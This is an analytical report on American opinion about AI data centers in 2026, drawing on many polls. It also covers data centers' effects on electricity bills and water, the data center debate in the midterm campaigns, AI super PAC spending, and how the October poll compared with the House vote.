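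The 9-point gap between rural and urban residents is more statistically reliable than the 6-point gap between rural and suburban residents. The margins of error listed earlier imply about 870 urban respondents, which gives the 9-point gap a margin of error of about 5.6 points, or 7.9 if only half the sample was asked the question. ABC points out that city dwellers are much less likely to face construction near their homes, but 69% of them still oppose it, so opposition doesn't depend on living where companies want to build.

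Support for building new data centers nationally was highest among MAGA Republicans, at 53%. The margin of error for this group is at least 4.6 points, so it is safer to call them divided than to say most of them want more data centers. They make up a little under a fifth of adults and account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points of support among all adults. Support among everyone else is about 25%.

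### What the 6-point gap shows

In the October poll, opposition to a local data center is only 6 points higher than opposition to building data centers at all. The gap would be much larger if most of the opposition came from a "not in my backyard" attitude, in which people accept that society needs things like prisons, landfills or power lines but object to having one near them.

In the poll, 72% of adults oppose a data center in their own community and 66% oppose building new ones nationally. The share who oppose only a local data center is therefore 6 points larger than the share who oppose new ones nationally but not in their own community. The second group must be small, but it could include a landowner hoping to sell to a developer. If it is 3% of adults, then 9% oppose only a local data center and 63% oppose both. About seven in eight local opponents (63 / 72) would then also oppose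 building data centers nationally.

The margin of error on the gap depends on whether the same people answered both questions. If they did, a sample with slightly too many critics of technology would push both results up, and most of the error would cancel out. The formula for the margin on a lead then applies, with *x* and *y* as the two shares. At 9% and 3%, the margin is about 1.4 points if the whole sample answered both questions and 1.9 points if the same half did, including the small correction for weighting. If each question went to a different half, the two errors would be independent and the margin would be about 3.7 points. In all three cases, the gap is larger than chance would produce, but with different halves nobody could calculate how many people oppose only a local data center.

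A June survey for Reuters gives a fuller answer. Ipsos (2026) asked 4,531 members of the same panel both questions and offered "neither support nor oppose" as a response.

| Answer in June | New data centers in the US | One in own community |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 6% | 4% |
| Somewhat support | 15% | 10% |
| Neither | 32% | 28% |
| Somewhat oppose | 21% | 17% |
| Strongly oppose | 24% | 40% |

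In June, total opposition was 44% nationally and 57% locally, a gap of 13 points, which was twice the gap in October. The question format probably explains the difference. Some people have no view on data centers in general but don't want one nearby. In June they could answer "neither" to the national question and "oppose" to the local one. In October they had to choose a side on the national question too, and many would have answered "oppose" to both questions.

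The biggest difference in June was in how strongly people objected. Strong opposition rose from 24% to 40% when people were asked about their own community, while mild opposition fell. Most opponents therefore also object to data centers elsewhere, but many object much more strongly when the data center would be near them.

Trump's strongest supporters may be more willing to support AI data centers nationally than in their own communities. In the October poll, more MAGA Republicans expressed support than opposition on the national question. But in September, the University of Massachusetts Amherst's UMass Poll found that 25% of the strongest MAGA supporters would support an AI data center in their local community and 42% would oppose it. The two polls defined the group differently, and only UMass offered a middle answer.

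### Opinion through 2026

Pew began the year by asking about data centers' effects. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) gives results for January 20 to 26, when a quarter of 8,512 adults had heard nothing about data centers. Pew asked the others whether data centers were mostly good or bad for five things:

| Effect on | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
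| Local jobs | 34% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Local tax revenue | 31% | 16% | 17% | 36% |
| Quality of life nearby | 8% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Home energy costs | 8% | 50% | 13% | 28% |
| The environment | 6% | 53% | 18% | 22% |

These results can't be used as a January baseline for the October poll's 72%, because someone can expect a data center to raise bills and still accept it for the jobs. Pew asked again later in the year, and *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that views had worsened by September, though many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

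Several other polls asked whether people would support or oppose a data center in their area. Gallup published *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* in May but conducted the interviews from March 2 to 18, at almost the same time as the first of two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

| Survey | Interviews | "Neither" offered | Oppose | Support | Neither |
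|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20 | Yes | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Apparently not | 71% | About 25% | – |
| Ipsos for Reuters | June 3–8 | Yes | 57% | 14% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Yes | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| UMass Poll | Published September 14 | Yes | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| October poll | October 9–13 | Apparently not | 72% | 28% at most | – |

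Gallup and Annenberg interviewed people in the same weeks but found levels of opposition 22 points apart. Nearly all of that gap comes from the middle answer. Among people who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey (49 / 70) and about 74% in Gallup's (71 / 96). A chart that placed Gallup's 71% in May, between Annenberg's 49% and 61%, would wrongly show opposition rising sharply and then falling.

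Readers could make the same mistake with the two Ipsos surveys. National opposition was 44% in June and 66% in October, but among people who took a side, it was 68% in June (44 / 65) and 69% in October (66 / 96). So there is no sign that national opinion changed in those four months.

Local opposition did rise earlier in the year. The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which asked the same question in two surveys. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% range of 9.0 to 16.1, according to the center's topline. Since these were the same people, the luck of drawing a different sample can't explain the change. Being asked in the spring may have made some of them pay more attention to the subject, but that is unlikely to account for so large a rise.

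Respondents apparently changed their minds about data centers but not about AI as a whole. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Annenberg describes protests in dozens of states, and pauses on permits for large data centers in New York and Texas, as the background to the second survey.

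Opposition grew in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Support fell from 33% to 17% among people aged 65 and over.

Answers to other repeated questions moved in the same direction. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), 50% of Americans in October opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January. Parks (2026) had already reported in July, in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, that opposition to data centers near home had risen since January across the political spectrum.

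The evidence for a further rise after midsummer is weaker. UMass's 65% is only 4 points above Annenberg's 61%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points. The Economist and YouGov also repeated their questions. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that 60% opposed a local data center in the earlier poll and 48% called new ones bad for the country. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) puts those figures at nearly two-thirds and 51% by the end of August. These changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

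The two polls without a middle answer show almost no change, with 71% opposed in Gallup's March survey and 72% in the October poll. This conflicts with Annenberg's result less than it seems to, because some of Annenberg's respondents moved from "neither" to "oppose" and might have chosen "oppose" from the start if there had been no middle answer. But support also fell by 7 points in Annenberg's survey, and a question without a middle answer should detect that. Sampling error could hide a rise in opposition of about 5 points between the Gallup and October polls. Gallup also asked specifically about data centers for AI, which may have raised its figure.

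Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, after the midterms, seems to show a decline in opposition since the October poll. In June, Rasmussen introduced the subject by telling likely voters that the computer industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand" from AI (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). If it used the same introduction in November, the wording alone could explain the lower result.

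Many people have formed these opinions with little information, and such opinions can change when a real project arrives. In the June survey for Reuters, 31% had heard a lot about the debates over data centers, 46% a little and 23% nothing. Climate Power (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, found in February that 43% had heard nothing about construction in their own community. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers.

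### Why people object

UMass asked people to explain their views in their own words and used AI to sort the answers. Of those answers, 28% mentioned environmental damage or the use of natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills and other costs. In Gallup's follow-up survey in April, half of opponents mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, which included noise. About a fifth mentioned the local quality of life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic costs.

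Jesse Rhodes, a co-director of the UMass poll, concludes that opposition to data centers isn't a stand-in for fear of AI. Annenberg's summer survey supports this. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. *Vast majority of Americans oppose data centers while using AI* (Rowe, 2026) reports that most respondents in another September poll opposed data centers, even though 69% said they used AI.

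Another co-director, Alexander Theodoridis, suggests that many Americans may not oppose data centers in general but don't want them near their homes. The reasons people give are mostly local, but someone who thinks data centers drain rivers also has a reason to oppose them in other people's towns. The October poll's 66% suggests that many people do oppose them there.

How many people seem worried about bills depends heavily on how pollsters ask.

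| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Reuters, June | Concerned that AI's electricity use could raise prices | 77% |
| Pew Research Center, January | Data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs | 50% of those who had heard of them |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | AI will have a negative impact on household utility costs | 38% |
| UMass Poll, September | Mentioned bills or costs in their own words | 10% |

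Pew's 50% excludes the quarter of adults who had heard nothing about data centers. As a share of all adults, it is about 38% (50% × 75%), the same as Annenberg's. The 77% is higher because people can be concerned about something that only "could" happen, so it does not measure how many people oppose data centers because of their bills. The 10% is low because people explaining their view usually mention only one or two reasons. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard, also reports that many Americans care more about how data centers might affect community life than about power bills.

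### Whether data centers raise bills and drain water

A new data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its network and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so the network costs customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing network can handle the extra demand, the cost falls to 8 cents. If the utility must spend another $50 million a year on lines and equipment, and spreads that expense over all customers, the cost rises to 12 cents.

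Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. They attributed most increases to other causes, such as spending on local grids, wildfires and the price of natural gas. But most of that period came before the current data center boom, and many grids had spare capacity then.

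The situation was different by 2025 in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to make sure there will be enough power plants to meet peak demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year beginning in June 2025, or about $140 for each of the region's roughly 67 million people. Businesses pay much of that, but if households paid 40%, an average household of 2.5 people would pay about $12 a month.

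In 2024, JLARC, the research agency of Virginia's legislature, found that the state's many data centers were paying their share of the power system's costs under existing rates. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. So the worry about bills is reasonable, especially where power is already scarce, though data centers aren't the main reason electricity has become expensive across the country.

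Water is mainly a local problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. That is equal to roughly 0.1% of the 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems supply. The power plants that supply the data centers used about twelve times as much water, often in other places. The total will have grown since 2023, but from a very small share.

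A single town can still have a serious problem. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers were using more than a quarter of the city's water by 2021. Water use depends heavily on the cooling design. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water but saves electricity, while closed systems use less water but more electricity. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Residents therefore can't judge from a national average whether the data center proposed for their town would strain its supply.

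Noise and land are also local issues that vary by site. JLARC found that data center noise was rarely loud enough to damage hearing, but that the constant hum disturbed some people living nearby. In Gallup's March survey, 53% of adults opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. Opposition to nuclear plants had never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

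### The case for building

Supporters mostly cite economic benefits. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55% of those who favored a local data center mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that Trump accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty over "tremendous amounts of money".

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centers than permanent jobs. JLARC found that a typical large data center in Virginia employed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once it opened. Construction takes a year or more, and workers can move from one project to the next while a region keeps building. In Virginia counties and cities with established data centers, the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue, which can pay for schools or keep other taxes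 down. States often forgo some tax revenue through exemptions, and Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

Pew's January results show that the public partly accepted this case. Among people who had heard of data centers, more thought they were good for local jobs and tax revenue than bad. Opponents may accept that these benefits exist but think they aren't worth the effect on their surroundings, or that someone else will receive them.

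The national argument for data centers is the race with China. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's national security institute, says that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects and will significantly hinder the US effort. A developer may build a blocked project elsewhere, but the delay still matters when the US is competing with China.

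Few people seem to expect AI to help in that race. In Annenberg's spring survey, 5% thought AI would have a positive impact on US competition with China, 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. The question is ambiguous, because a "negative impact" could mean that the US would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous. Still, people who don't think AI will help the US compete with China are unlikely to accept a data center for that reason.

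### What happens when a project comes with conditions

The October poll asked about data centers in general. Real proposals come with terms, such as a promise to pay for new power lines or to use recycled water, and support can be much higher when a poll question mentions those terms.

In a survey of 5,428 people from January 30 to February 3, Climate Power's *Polling Memo* (2026) found that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points. In May, Navigator Research tested a statement that the country should build more data centers in a way that protects consumers and the environment, with tech companies paying "their fair share". Support exceeded opposition by 44 points, compared with only 4 points for a statement in favor of slowing or stopping construction.

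These results show that some opposition is conditional, but they probably overstate how much. Navigator's first statement combines several popular promises, so a person who wants tech companies to pay more may agree with it without wanting more data centers. Its opening words also imply that building will continue. Neither result describes a specific site or includes an opponent's reply, and both surveys came before Annenberg measured the rise in opposition.

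A favorable statement can draw more support than a direct question, even when the statement includes no conditions. In the June survey for Reuters, 33% said the statement that rapid building is "mainly a good thing for the country" described their views at least somewhat well, but only 21% of the same people supported new data centers when asked directly. Most of the 33% chose "somewhat well", an easy answer for someone without a firm opinion.

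A promise to pay for power also doesn't address objections about water, land and noise, and people who distrust the industry may not believe it. Strong opposition to a local data center was 40% in Ipsos's June survey, 44% in Annenberg's summer survey and 48% in Gallup's. If none of these opponents would accept any terms, a developer would need support from 83% (50 / 60) to 96% (50 / 52) of the remaining adults to reach half of all adults in a typical community.

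## AI and data centers in the midterm campaign

Most candidates took their positions on data centers over the summer, before Ipsos began interviewing for the October poll. Ads about data centers ran mainly in September and October, and voters in many states were already seeing them when the AI results came out on October 21.

### What campaigns spent on data center ads

By early September, AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads, had found 15,000 airings related to data centers, at an estimated cost of $7.6 million, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026). On October 31, Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026) reported a far higher AdImpact total. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gave an even higher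 one. The advocacy group Tech Oversight published its own count in *The AI Election* (2026).

| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AdImpact, early September | Airings related to data centers | $7.6 million |
| Tech Oversight, just before the election | Ads on tech accountability and AI in 136 races | About $60 million |
| AdImpact, October 31 | Ads about data centers in the general election | $173 million |
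| AdImpact, November 6 | Television ads mentioning data centers | Over $380 million |

The last two figures differ by more than $200 million. Three more days of advertising can't explain that gap, and neither can the primaries if AdImpact had found only $7.6 million by September. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes every ad that mentions data centers, however briefly. If a candidate spent $1 million on an ad about grocery prices with one line about data centers, the whole $1 million would count. It would therefore be wrong to say that campaigns spent $380 million attacking data centers.

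*How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion. Ads that mentioned data centers made up about 3% of that (380 / 12,000), and ads about data centers made up about 1.4%. Both shares must have been higher in the fall, since the $12 billion covers the whole election cycle.

Democrats spent $140 million of the $173 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Nearly all of the ads were negative, and AdImpact couldn't identify any that made an overtly positive case for data centers when Otterbein and Thompson asked for one. Javaid (2026) had already reported in early September, in *Voters are fed up with data centers*, that Republicans were attacking data centers too.

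Tech Oversight found that the most common ads connected tech companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. One ad in Arizona linked Republican congressman Eli Crane to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and to "data center handouts". Other ads were about protecting children or insurers using AI to deny health coverage. The group counted only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024.

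Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so more than 130 campaigns can't have chosen this one by accident. That is reasonable evidence that the message did well in tests. But consultants also copy each other, and a message that persuades people in a test may not change many votes. The group also wants Democrats to keep campaigning this way, so it has a reason to make the ads sound effective.

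### Texas

Republican governor Greg Abbott had spent years attracting data centers to Texas. His Democratic opponent, state representative Gina Hinojosa, blamed much of the boom on a 2015 law Abbott signed that exempts data centers from taxes on the electricity they use, the San Antonio Current reported. In November 2025, Abbott welcomed a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". The Hinojosa campaign's *“Data centers become flash point” in Texas Governor’s Race* (2026) quotes the remark from The Hill.

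Abbott had changed course on data centers by June. Hinojosa responded "Nice try" in the campaign's *Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Reversal* (2026). By late July, Abbott had ordered regulators to make sure data centers weren't raising Texans' electricity bills, according to Fortune (2026). He had also promised to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year and to keep data centers out of "rural Texas neighborhoods", a phrase Hinojosa called doublespeak.

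That month Hinojosa asked Gov. Abbott to stop approving new data centers until the legislature had passed statewide rules, according to Ardary (2026), *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act*. In September Abbott announced a moratorium, but only for rural communities. His spokesman told The Daily Signal that the state would deny a grid connection to any project that took water or power Texans needed (*Texas Governor's Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*).

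By October, both candidates wanted to end the tax breaks and pause at least some construction. Hinojosa's broader pause would cover the whole state until the legislature met in January (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). She also wanted to make developers hire union labor and to stop them from using nondisclosure agreements (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

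She also argued that voters couldn't trust Abbott to follow through. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws," she said in the Hinojosa campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026). The Texas Tribune found that Abbott had received $9 million from donors connected to data centers. About $4.9 million of it came from people and groups that develop, own or operate them, and the rest came from donors with indirect financial ties.

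Most of the local disputes were outside the cities. Developers planned at least 248 data centers in Texas, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas, where county officials have little power to regulate development, as The Texas Tribune also found. Residents who wanted to stop a data center often had to turn to the state or the courts. Several rural counties sued, citing pollution, water use and the loss of family farmland, according to ABC News' *Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue* (2026).

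Abbott told ABC that rural Texans were "coming to my side" once they knew his strategy. The state's Republican agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called Abbott's promises "smoke and mirrors", though Miller had lost his primary to a challenger Abbott backed.

### Ohio

Ohio's candidates for governor were Amy Acton, a Democrat who ran the state health department early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican entrepreneur who had run for president. By July 23, both wanted to regulate data centers (Trau, 2026, *Data centers have become a political issue*). Four days later, Acton backed a moratorium on new data centers that don't meet a handful of conditions (Ingles, 2026, *Ohio governor candidate Amy Acton urges conditional moratorium on new data centers*).

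In August Ramaswamy announced three "nonnegotiable" requirements, including free electricity for families living near a data center, according to The Review's *Ramaswamy, Acton take positions on data centers* (2026). The free electricity may cost little compared with a project worth billions. If a household's electricity costs $1,800 a year, supplying 1,000 homes would cost $1.8 million a year.

A conditional moratorium and a list of nonnegotiable requirements are much the same in practice, since both would allow data centers that meet the terms and stop those that don't. The candidates' disagreement was therefore over the terms. The October poll can't show which candidate's terms Ohioans preferred, because its questions were only about data centers in general.

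The governor also has indirect power over the issue because, as Henry (2026) points out in *Candidates Highlight Data Center Plans. Next Ohio Governor Will Select Regulators*, the winner will choose the people who regulate the industry. Ohio's utilities commission, for example, decides how power companies can charge data centers. In July 2025 it required new large data centers in one utility's territory, which includes the Columbus area, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for lines and equipment that a data center requested but didn't need.

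Signs against a nearby project lined the streets of Ashville, a village south of Columbus. One of the world's largest data centers was under construction in Wood County, in the northwest. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, ran an ad saying the data center was there because his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "gave away $2.5 billion" to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) quotes the ad.

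Data centers were a "surprise flashpoint" in the Ohio governor's race by late October, according to *Data centers become a flashpoint in Ohio's gubernatorial race* (Shakur, 2026). *Candidates for Ohio governor focus on data centers* (Ingles, 2026) reported on October 26 that Acton and Ramaswamy had both launched ads about each other's positions in the last full week of the campaign. Yet AdImpact's figures, published five days later, show Democrats spending nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio and Republicans spending nothing. The Republican figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the data may have stopped before Ramaswamy's ad appeared, or AdImpact may have classified the ad under another subject.

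### South Carolina

Senator Darline Graham, a Republican seeking a full term, openly supported data centers and, unlike Abbott, has shown no sign of changing her position. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and paid for a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), that quotes Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers."

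The site also accuses Graham of backing a bill that gave data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. One of the two articles it cites is about Trump's 2025 tax law, which also benefited factories. The site doesn't propose any data center policy. It asks people to vote for Andrews to protect their land and water, although a senator has little say over where data centers go.

The site describes two local disputes. In Spartanburg, a company was converting a former Kohler plumbing-fixtures plant into a $2.8 billion computing center with its own power plant. Residents went to court, arguing they had been denied a meaningful public review. In August, state regulators decided that the rules for public power plants did not apply to the project. In Colleton County, farmers worried about their land and water, while other residents welcomed the investment.

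Outside money helped Graham but also gave Andrews something to attack. By late September, according to the site, a pro-AI group had spent more than $1.1 million on the race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the total reached $4.8 million. The data center industry was also spending on elections for the first time, and Graham was its first priority, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026). The issue divided the candidates more clearly than in Texas or Ohio. WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026) reports that it affected some voters personally.

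### Georgia and Wisconsin

In Georgia the argument began a year earlier, over electricity bills. The state elects the five members of its Public Service Commission, which sets rates for the main electricity company, Georgia Power. In November 2025, after a series of rate increases, Democrats won both seats on the ballot. Fortune (2025) called the politics of AI infrastructure a possible "sleeper issue" for the midterms. In December, before the new members took office, the commission approved a large expansion of Georgia Power's generating capacity, mostly to supply data centers.

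By 2026, the Democratic platform in the governor's race included a hard line on data centers, according to ABC News. The Democrat won an office that Republicans had held since 2003.

David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. After his Republican opponent attacked him for this, Crowley came out for a moratorium and for ending their sales tax exemption. The pressure for tighter restrictions came from a Republican in this race, although Democrats bought most of the ads on the subject nationally.

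### Money from the AI industry and from supporters of regulation

Two networks of super PACs spent money on AI policy. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife were other major donors. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favors stronger safeguards and is separate from the polling company of the same name. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

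AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure of $250 million, but that total also includes groups funded by the cryptocurrency industry.

The biggest fight was in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, the two groups' spending on the race was about 29% of the $79 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a clear win for either side.

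In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can earn a group goodwill in Congress, but it also raises the group's win rate, so a high win rate is weak evidence that its money decided any races. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million for Graham.

Many of the networks' ads didn't mention AI. About two-thirds of adults wanted more regulation, so an ad praising a candidate for going easy on AI companies would have been a poor way to win votes. In the New York primary, Leading the Future instead attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a company whose software immigration authorities use. An industry group can get what it needs from such ads, legislators who will vote its way and others who are afraid to vote against it, without changing what voters think of AI. Stan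 (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the industry's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

Public First had less reason to avoid the subject, because its position was popular. But a popular position wins few votes if people care more about something else, so a group that wants its candidate to win will often do better with an ad about prices or immigration.

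*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Republicans between Trump and their own voters

Trump supported data centers throughout the campaign. In August he wrote that communities should reject them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". The October poll found that 58% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community.

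A small number of those opponents could matter in a close race. Suppose Republicans cast 45 of every 100 votes in a state, and 58% of them, or about 26, oppose a data center nearby. If one in ten of those opponents switched to the Democrat, the margin would shift by about 5 points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The poll doesn't show that anywhere near that many would switch, but a candidate in a close race might still want to avoid the risk.

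Republicans dealt with the conflict in several ways. Abbott and Ramaswamy offered restrictions without criticizing Trump, and Crowley's opponent in Wisconsin used the issue against a Democrat. In Congress, Husted sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to keep households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill did not pass.

To turn out Trump's most loyal supporters, national Republican strategists kept him at the center of the campaign, Newsweek reports. MAGA Inc., a super PAC allied with Trump, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads promoting him and his agenda. On data centers, this strategy was least risky with MAGA Republicans, 53% of whom supported building more of them nationally.

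Republicans in Congress were also more favorable to data centers than Democrats, averaging 3.64 to the Democrats' 1.97 on Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The 58% is about nearby data centers, so these averages don't directly contradict it.

### Where Democrats disagreed

Democrats broadly agreed that data centers should face tighter rules but disagreed on whether to stop building them. Hinojosa wanted a statewide pause, Acton wanted one with conditions, and Crowley had opposed any moratorium. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania declared his state "all in on AI" in 2025 and began calling for new guardrails only in 2026. In the 2025 race for governor of Virginia, Abigail Spanberger asked tech companies to pay their "fair share" toward the grid.

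Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found the same division among the winners. Of the 34 candidates for governor, from both parties, whose victories the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, but only 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

Democrats also had to decide whether to take the industry's money. Tech Oversight urged them to give up Silicon Valley fundraisers and warned that returning to light regulation would create resentment among their voters in 2028.

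### Whether anyone used the October poll

ABC News, one of the poll's sponsors, made the clearest use of it during the campaign. On October 31, in its article on Texas, ABC reported that the poll had found 69% of Texans opposed to new data centers in their communities. ABC's main article on the poll gives no result for Texas, but it gives 69% as the figure for urban residents and for people aged 65 and over. The Texas figure could therefore come from an unpublished breakdown or from a mix-up.

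Even if the Texas figure is a real breakdown, it isn't very precise. Texas has about 9% of American adults, so Ipsos probably interviewed about 230 Texans. The margin of error would be nearly 7 points, or more than 9 if only half of them answered the question. Ipsos also weights the sample to match the whole country, not each state, so its Texans may not be typical of Texas. The figure shows that most Texans in the sample were opposed, but it isn't reliable enough to compare Texas with the national 72%.

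Some news sites reported the poll's results. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quoted ABC's article the morning it came out. In a retrospective published the day after the election, Newsweek cited Gallup's survey for the claim that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center.

No candidate, party committee or super PAC is known to have cited the October poll, and it is not known to have influenced how candidates handled the issue. Hinojosa and Acton had called for moratoriums in July, and Andrews's website was online by September 28, eleven days before the poll's first interview.

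## Testing the poll against the November vote

The midterms gave an official result to compare with the October poll's question about the House vote. They also produced dozens of local votes on data centers and a very large survey of voters, which test the poll's AI results less directly.

### The House vote

In the October poll, likely voters preferred Democratic House candidates by 52% to 44%. Democrats did much better than that in the November vote. In provisional national totals as of November 12, the Democratic share was the largest in a midterm since 1974 (King, 2026, *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*).

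| | October poll, likely voters | National vote, provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 52% | 56.1% |
| Republicans | 44% | 42.4% |
| Democratic lead | 8 points | 13.7 points |

The Cook Political Report's count of the House vote showed nearly the same lead, 13.5 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). Democrats won both chambers. By November 22 they had 258 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 44, with four races undecided. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

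The poll had the right winner but understated the lead by nearly 6 points. The formula for leads gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the poll was consistent with a Democratic lead of about 4 to 12 points. The result was outside that range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the miss. Most of the error was in the Democratic share, and the Republican share was within the poll's 2.2-point margin of error for voters.

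Late deciders could account for some of the gap between the poll and the vote. In Ipsos's topline, 3% of likely voters said they would not vote in the House race, and 1% were undecided or skipped the question. If all of them had ended up voting Democratic, the lead would have been 12 points, but they probably didn't all do so. Others may have changed their minds in the three weeks after the interviews. Ipsos may also have underestimated how keen Democrats were to vote, which would have made its figure too low. Its estimates of who would vote gave Democrats no extra advantage, since they led by 8 points among both registered and likely voters.

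The poll's other question about Congress erred in the opposite direction, and would have overestimated the Democrats' lead by about 10 points if used as a forecast. Adults preferred Democratic control to Republican control by 24 points, 59% to 35%. The respondents included people who don't vote, and the question attached a reason to each option.

### What the miss means for the AI results

The poll's miss on the vote is little reason to doubt its AI results, which barely depend on the sample's party balance. About 3 in every 100 respondents would have to move from the Republican column to the Democratic one to turn an 8-point lead into one of nearly 14 points. Correcting the sample by that much would raise the share who call AI bad for society (57%) by about half a point, and the share who oppose a local data center (72%) by about 0.7 points.

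Even a perfect forecast of the November vote would have suggested only that Ipsos had the right political balance, not that its AI questions were well worded or that enough people who distrust technology had joined the panel. There is no official count of Americans who think AI is bad for society, so the poll's result on that question can only be compared with other surveys.

### Ballot measures on data centers

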